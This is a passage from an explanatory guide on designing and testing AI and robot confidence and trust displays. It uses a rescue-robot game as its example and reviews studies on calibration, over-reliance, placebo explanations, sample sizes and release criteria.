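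The players had also said nitrogen and kept their answer. If they had gone by the higher score, they would have been wrong. Across the matches, decisions based on the scores were right only 52.3 percent of the time. Teams seldom used the scores. They named confidence as the reason for 2.2 percent of their revised answers, compared with 54.8 percent for agreement between the agents.

Different developers had built the agents, so one agent's 93 percent didn't mean the same as another's. A trust display that shows the robot's chance of success next to the player's has the same problem, because players will compare the two numbers. The designer has to check both numbers against actual outcomes before showing them together.

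### Displays that people misread

Even a good estimate can't help people who misunderstand it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of staffing needs with 16 hospital employees, 12 of whom managed wards and planned shifts. The forecasts covered patient care and staff absences over the next 30 days. One version showed only a line of expected values. Another added a lighter band around the line to show the range of likely values, and a third also compared last month's forecasts with what had happened.

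Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at an average of 5.00 out of 7 without the band and 3.94 with it, a significant drop. Their ratings averaged 4.44 for the version with past results, which did not differ significantly from either of the other averages.

People's lower confidence does not seem to be a good outcome, because their answers suggest they noticed that something was uncertain without knowing which days to worry about. When the researchers asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, average scores were between 0.28 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many people got these questions wrong even though an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

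Participants' performance on the other questions did not change significantly. The most practical question was which days needed action, and average scores on it were at least 0.94 in every version. The screen already highlighted those days, so the band added almost nothing. Participants read forecasts but did not commit to a staffing plan, so the experiment can't show whether the band would have improved a real schedule.

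Misreading can't explain every disappointing result. In Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, the message about needing help was hard to misunderstand, but it still worked much better when the estimate behind it was good. Designers can test for misreading by asking people what the display means. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment on skin cancer screening in which stating uncertainty as a frequency, such as cases out of 100, helped people rely on the AI more appropriately.

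### Too little room to improve

A display can't improve decisions that people already make well. Ingram and colleagues' participants accepted only 7 percent of the wrong labels on clear images because the errors were easy to see, so a confidence score could help little. The blurred images left far more room for improvement, so this explanation applies only to the clear ones.

It also covers only part of Ma and colleagues' result. People without help were already right in about 80 percent of the cases where the AI's advice was right, so good advice could not add much. Their overall score implies that they were right in about 54 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong. If they had followed all the right advice and ignored all the wrong advice, they would have scored about 86 percent instead of 72, but seeing the AI's confidence did not enable them to do this. They did especially badly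 when the AI was wrong despite high confidence.

The worked example suggests a more specific version of this explanation, that people struggle with the same cases as the agent. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found this in a 2020 experiment that Poelitz and colleagues summarize. People rightly followed confident recommendations more often than uncertain ones, but their decisions did not improve because they also had difficulty with the cases in which the AI's confidence was low.

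The trivia teams show how people and agents can benefit from working together when they know different things. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59.4 percent of the time. After seeing the agents' answers, the teams reached 81.7 percent, slightly more than they would have scored by always picking the better of their two agents' answers. The question writers had looked for topics on which either people or AI would struggle, so most jobs will offer less scope for cooperation. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and human players would probably have less to contribute if the agents used newer models.

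### Feedback that makes the display redundant

In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 chatbot users, the indicators stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right. This is easy to explain, since people who already know whether an answer is right have no further use for a forecast of its accuracy.

People's first impressions are more worrying, because they rated answers with high confidence indicators as more accurate (3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62) even though the indicators had no connection with accuracy. This difference was as large as the one between their ratings of right and wrong answers.

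When people had seen a high-confidence indicator, their trust also fell slightly further after they learned the truth. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be safer for this reason. But understating confidence has a drawback too, because people will take over cases that the agent would have got right. In the worked example, when the robot wrongly marks a clear image as doubtful, the first player decides instead. The robot gets 90 percent of clear images right, while the first player gets 65 percent right.

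Feedback also matters in longer use, because people can learn an agent's overall reliability from its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which students talked with assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or mixed. When the students found out after each conversation whether the assistant had been right, they came to rely on the different assistants to different degrees. In the second experiment, 128 students got no such feedback, and their reliance did not change systematically over time in any group.

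People may also give more weight to an AI's track record than to its stated confidence. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, in which an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did.

The trivia players also learned from results. They knew nothing about the agents at first, but they increasingly picked the right one when two agents disagreed on hard questions. In another part of the game, teams had to decide whether to let an agent answer by itself before seeing its answer. They could mute an agent for the rest of a match, and one team did immediately after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

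Gor and colleagues estimate that muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams and gave them 79 percent of the points they would have gained with perfect foresight. But only 9 percent of the muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73 percent came too late, often after the agent had already lost points for the team.

Knowing how good an agent usually is doesn't tell people which case will go wrong next. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's comparison group knew their aid's overall reliability but still had more stalls than the pilots who saw its confidence change. In Warmsley and colleagues' study, accurate requests for help were useful even though participants saw the classifier's label after every image. So although redundancy explains the chatbot result well, it is a weak reason to leave confidence off a screen that people use before they know the outcome.

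A rescue player may see the robot try to clear only one or two trees in ten minutes. If it fails on the way to the last critically injured victim, the player learns about its limits too late to act on them. A tested estimate is therefore most useful for trees, provided that it appears while the player can still choose another route. The robot removes stones often, so the player may learn as much from watching a few successes as from seeing a percentage.

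## Testing a display before people rely on it

Displaying an accurate estimate can still do harm. People may misread it, the robot may not act as the display led them to expect, or the player may look at the display so long that they walk past a victim. It makes sense to start with the simplest tests. Showing still images to ten people will reveal the worst misreadings, and recorded missions are enough to check whether the robot's behaviour matches the display. Measuring the effect on decisions and workload takes a proper experiment, with several sessions if it is to show whether a benefit lasts.

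### Can people read it?

The designer shows people still images of the screen and asks them what the robot will do or what a mark means. The questions below are for a display that shows the robot's decision in words, marks the thresholds on the bars and fills the bars with colour as belief confidence rises.

| On the screen | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Searching: checking your rooms" | You report that area 3 is clear. Will the robot check it? | Yes |
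| "Victims: working alone" | The robot finds a mildly injured victim. Will it wait for you? | No |
| Competence above its mark, willingness below | Which of the two stops the robot from asking for your help? | Willingness |
| A tall bar with almost no colour in it | Has the recent evidence about you been consistent? | Not yet |
| "Obstacles: working alone", with a tree ahead | Would the robot ask for help with this tree if it trusted you more? | No, only the robot can remove trees |
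| "Chance of clearing this tree in time: 70%" | In ten cases like this, how often would the robot fail? | About three times |

The question about the tree is the easiest to overlook. A player who gets it wrong will interpret everything the robot does alone as a sign of distrust.

People can guess the correct answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, so the designer should also ask for reasons. Some people should answer from the briefing alone. If they do as well as those who saw the display, the questions don't test the display. The designer should also repeat the questions with each image visible for only two seconds, because a player in the middle of a mission won't study the screen for longer.

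Testing a display with ten people is enough to find the common mistakes. If a quarter of all users would misread a mark, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of the ten will misread it. Estimating how common a mistake is takes a larger group.

### Does it match what the agent does?

For this check, the software records what was on the screen at each decision and what the robot did next. It has to record the screen itself, because the robot's internal values won't reveal a late update. The designer leaves out trees and rocks, where the robot has no choice about working alone or together. Here are invented results for 200 decisions:

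| On the screen | Robot asked for help | Robot worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Asking for your help" | 156 | 4 |
| "Working alone" | 12 | 28 |

The screen matched the robot's action 184 times, or 92 percent of the time. That is 8 percentage points better than a screen that always read "Asking for your help", which would have matched 84 percent of the time. When the screen read "Working alone", the robot asked for help in 12 of 40 cases. In those 12 cases, a player who believed the message and set off across the map would have kept the robot waiting.

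Sorting the mismatches helps find their cause. If they occur mostly at low belief confidence, the robot's random draw is probably responsible. If they occur just after an estimate has changed, the display is updating too slowly.

Real players may not produce enough low scores for this check, since trust was consistently high in the Delft study. The designer can instead write scripts that play badly in specific ways and repeat those missions with almost no effort. One script might announce rooms and never enter them, while another might agree to every rescue and get stuck in the water.

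### Does it improve decisions?

A hypothetical agent gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right. People can accept each piece or reject it and work out the answer themselves. When they reject it, they answer correctly 60 percent of the time, sometimes by reaching the same answer as the agent.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 72 | 68 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 18 | 8 |
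| Advice rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Correct answers after rejecting | 6 | 14.4 |
| Correct answers in total | 78 | 82.4 |

Without the display, people accept 90 percent of the right advice and 90 percent of the wrong advice, so they aren't telling the two apart. With it, they accept 85 percent of the right advice and 40 percent of the wrong advice. Accuracy rises from 78 to 82.4 percent, although overall acceptance falls from 90 to 76 percent.

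A team that relied only on a trust questionnaire would miss this improvement. People who have just caught more of the agent's mistakes may well rate the agent lower, and if the team wanted higher trust, it would then discard the better design.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that compare what people and AI achieve together with what people achieve alone. It is just as important to compare the joint result with what the agent achieves alone. Accepting all the advice would give 80 correct answers, and people without the display score lower than that. People with the display score higher, but only because they are good enough at the task. If they were right only half the time after rejecting advice, they would also score 80.

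Many experiments use measures that can't show any of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people's reliance on AI. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people changed their answers after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether the advice was right. It is more useful to report *over-reliance* (accepting wrong advice) separately from *under-reliance* (rejecting right advice). In the example, the display cuts over-reliance from 90 to 40 percent and raises under-reliance from 10 to 15 percent.

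People also accept advice because it matches what they already thought. To allow for this, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer before seeing the advice. The informative cases are those in which the person and the agent disagree and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results:

| First answer | Advice | Person keeps their answer | Person changes it |
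|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |

Suppose a person starts out wrong in 30 of the 80 cases where the advice is right, and changes their answer in 21 of those 30. Their *relative AI reliance* is 21 out of 30, or 70 percent. If they start out right in 12 of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong, and keep their answer in 9 of those 12, their *relative self-reliance* is 9 out of 12, or 75 percent. In the other 50 cases with right advice, they already agreed with the agent, so those cases can't be used to judge the display.

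Averages can hide large differences between situations. Gor and colleagues report low error rates for their trivia teams, with 3.9 percent under-reliance and 1.7 percent over-reliance. But teams switched to a right answer 82 percent of the time when both agents gave it, compared with 45 percent when the agents disagreed. The designer of a rescue display could analyze test results separately for cases where the display matches what the player sees on the map and cases where it doesn't.

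Committing to an answer before seeing the advice is a known way to reduce over-reliance. A rescue player won't stop to write down an answer, so a test that asks for one first may make people look more careful than they will be in practice. One group should therefore do the task without giving a first answer.

A test of a score about the player should measure how well the player and robot work together, because the score gives the player no advice to follow or reject. When the screen shows that the robot will check area 3, a sensible player searches somewhere else. The designer can count the rooms both partners search and the victims they rescue, and measure how long each waits for the other. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends running a small pilot and registering such a study in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering outcome afterwards.

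### What questionnaires and compliance leave out

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which has twelve statements such as "The system is dependable". McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* with short stories about AI systems, such as a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. The assistant scored an average of 5.03 out of 7 when the story described it performing well and 3.38 when it performed badly. The scores also predicted whether people intended to use a system. The researchers also made a three-statement version, which is short enough to repeat during a task. But people in these studies only read about the systems and didn't have to rely on them.

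People's behavior is less closely related to their trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust explained about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. People with less trust used the underlying evidence more, which may be what a designer wants.

A trust score is also hard to act on. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, point out that nobody can say what a 5 means on such a scale or how it differs from a 6. Some scales reduce this problem by asking for percentages. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes one on which people estimate how often a robot will meet specific criteria. The designer can compare an answer such as "it will clear 60 percent of the trees in time" with the robot's record.

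Adding more trust questions may not help. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people rate 15 AI predictions about skin lesions for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The three ratings were nearly interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. They were also more sensitive to what people had been told about the system than a general trust questionnaire was.

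*Compliance*, the share of an agent's requests that a person carries out, measures behaviour, but people may comply because they are struggling. Dumitrescu found that compliance had almost no correlation with trust in the robot (-0.09) and a negative correlation with satisfaction (-0.42). She suggests that people who found the mission difficult depended more on the robot and enjoyed it less. Carrying out a bad request also counts as a success under this measure.

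### What does it cost?

In the usual workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate things such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It is quick, but people answer it from memory, and a high rating doesn't show whether the display or the flooded map caused the workload. A second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, measures spare attention during the mission. It also uses up some of that attention, so every group needs to do it.

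Eye tracking shows where people look and for how long, though a long look can mean interest or confusion. Mouse tracking is cheaper, but it misses people who look without moving the mouse, as happened in Dumitrescu's study.

The best measure of a display's drawbacks is what people miss while using it. In the rescue game, the software can record the time between a victim coming into view and the player reporting it. If the display saves a minute of duplicate searching but players take ten seconds longer to notice each victim, the designer can compare the time saved with the time lost, which isn't possible when the drawback is measured as a workload rating of 5 instead of 4.

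### Does the effect last?

Measuring trust only once can be misleading if the timing is wrong. In Hunt's *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time with an explanation. A questionnaire given only straight after the refusal would not have shown this benefit. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) report in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that a third of the studies they examined measured trust only once.

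People don't necessarily improve with practice either. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that trust became better calibrated over 15 cases. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people went along with an always-wrong assistant 21 percent of the time when they got feedback on the right answers and 48 percent of the time when they didn't. A test that reveals the right answers will therefore make a display look safer than it will be in a job where people seldom learn them.

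Three missions on different days would be a reasonable minimum for testing the rescue robot's display. The robot should make a serious mistake in one of them, so that the designer can see how people use the display afterwards. A fourth mission without the display would show whether people can cope if the display fails.

### Which groups to compare

A test that compares a display only with no display can't show why the display works. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to online workers using a computer that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, a second got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which means the pawn attacks both pieces at once.

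Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. During practice, people given empty explanations scored significantly higher than people given none. When they then had to solve puzzles without help, the average score of people who had received empty explanations fell by 21 percent, while the average score of those who had received useful ones rose by 2 percent. The researchers discarded 44 percent of the test attempts as unfinished or careless, and useful explanations did not do significantly better than none, so the evidence that useful explanations teach people is modest. The study provides stronger evidence that satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one.

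*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites earlier studies in which empty explanations led to misplaced trust or more agreement with an AI. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) similarly tested written explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, and a comparison with placebo explanations showed that the presence of text caused the increase. The judges were language models, so the study is more useful as an example of how to design a test than as evidence about people.

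A trust display needs at least three comparison groups:

- **No display** shows the total effect, good or bad.
- **Reasons without scores** shows whether the scores add anything. The robot might write "You didn't come to area 4, so I will carry this victim alone", with no bars.
- **Shuffled values** show whether the information matters. Each player sees the bars recorded from another player's mission, so the bars move believably but have nothing to do with this player.

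If the real and shuffled displays raise trust equally, the rise is a placebo effect. The real display may still be worth having if its users make better decisions and users of the shuffled display don't. The study still needs a group without a display, because shuffled values can make decisions worse and so make the real display look better than it is. People in the shuffled group see false scores about themselves, so the study needs ethical approval, and the researchers must tell them the truth afterwards.

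Everything else should be the same for every group, including the laptops, the briefing and the robot's mistakes. In Ventura and colleagues' study, the cases a person happened to see affected their ratings more than what the researchers told them about the system did.

### How many people to test

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 significance threshold. For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the difference, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes 16 ÷ 0.25 = 64 people per group, and detecting 0.3 takes about 178.

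With 20 people per group, as in the Delft study, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. A test this small can also miss harm, so a finding of "no significant increase in workload" is weak evidence that the display doesn't increase workload.

Comparing the display with three other groups also requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the sample to about 85 people per group, or 340 in total. That is close to the average of 309 in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A designer who can't recruit that many people can have each person use two versions in random order. If people's scores on the two versions correlate at 0.5, about 34 people are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. This design works badly when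 one version shows shuffled values, because people who notice that those bars are meaningless may also doubt the real ones.

If 64 players each respond to 20 requests, the analysis can't treat the 1,280 responses as if they came from 1,280 people. Each player also needs to see enough wrong advice. A player who gets ten pieces of advice from an agent that is right 80 percent of the time sees only about two wrong ones, which is too few to judge that player's over-reliance. It is better to add missions than to make the agent less reliable, because frequent mistakes would make people warier than they will be in real use.

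The choice of participants also matters. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review used novices. Tests with students can show that a bar is confusing, but the final test needs rescue workers who have something to lose, such as a bonus that shrinks with every victim left behind.

### What should stop a release

The team should write down its limits before it sees any results. For example, it might decide that the share of wrong advice that people accept may rise by no more than 5 percentage points, even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error. The table gives suggested rules for the main failures.

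| Failure | Sign in the data | Stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Wrong answers about what the robot will do next | Yes |
| Contradiction | The robot's action differs from the screen | Yes, if players act on the message |
| Poor calibration | Stated chances differ from actual results | Yes, until repaired |
| Over-reliance | People accept more wrong advice | Yes, if it exceeds the limit |
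| Under-reliance | People reject more right advice | Yes, if overall results get worse |
| Distraction | Players notice victims later or miss them | Yes |
| Unfairness | One group gets lower scores for the same behaviour | Yes |
| Working to the score | Scores rise but rooms searched do not | Yes, if the robot acts on the score |
| Placebo effect | Shuffled values improve decisions just as much | Remove the scores and test again |
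| Fading benefit | The improvement disappears by the third mission | No, but simplify the display or drop it |
| Dislike | Low satisfaction, with good decisions | No, but find out why |

Any change to the robot's scoring rules or thresholds invalidates the earlier comparison between the display and the robot's behaviour, even if the display looks the same. The designer should then rerun the scripted missions, and repeat the experiment on decisions if the displayed values have shifted noticeably.
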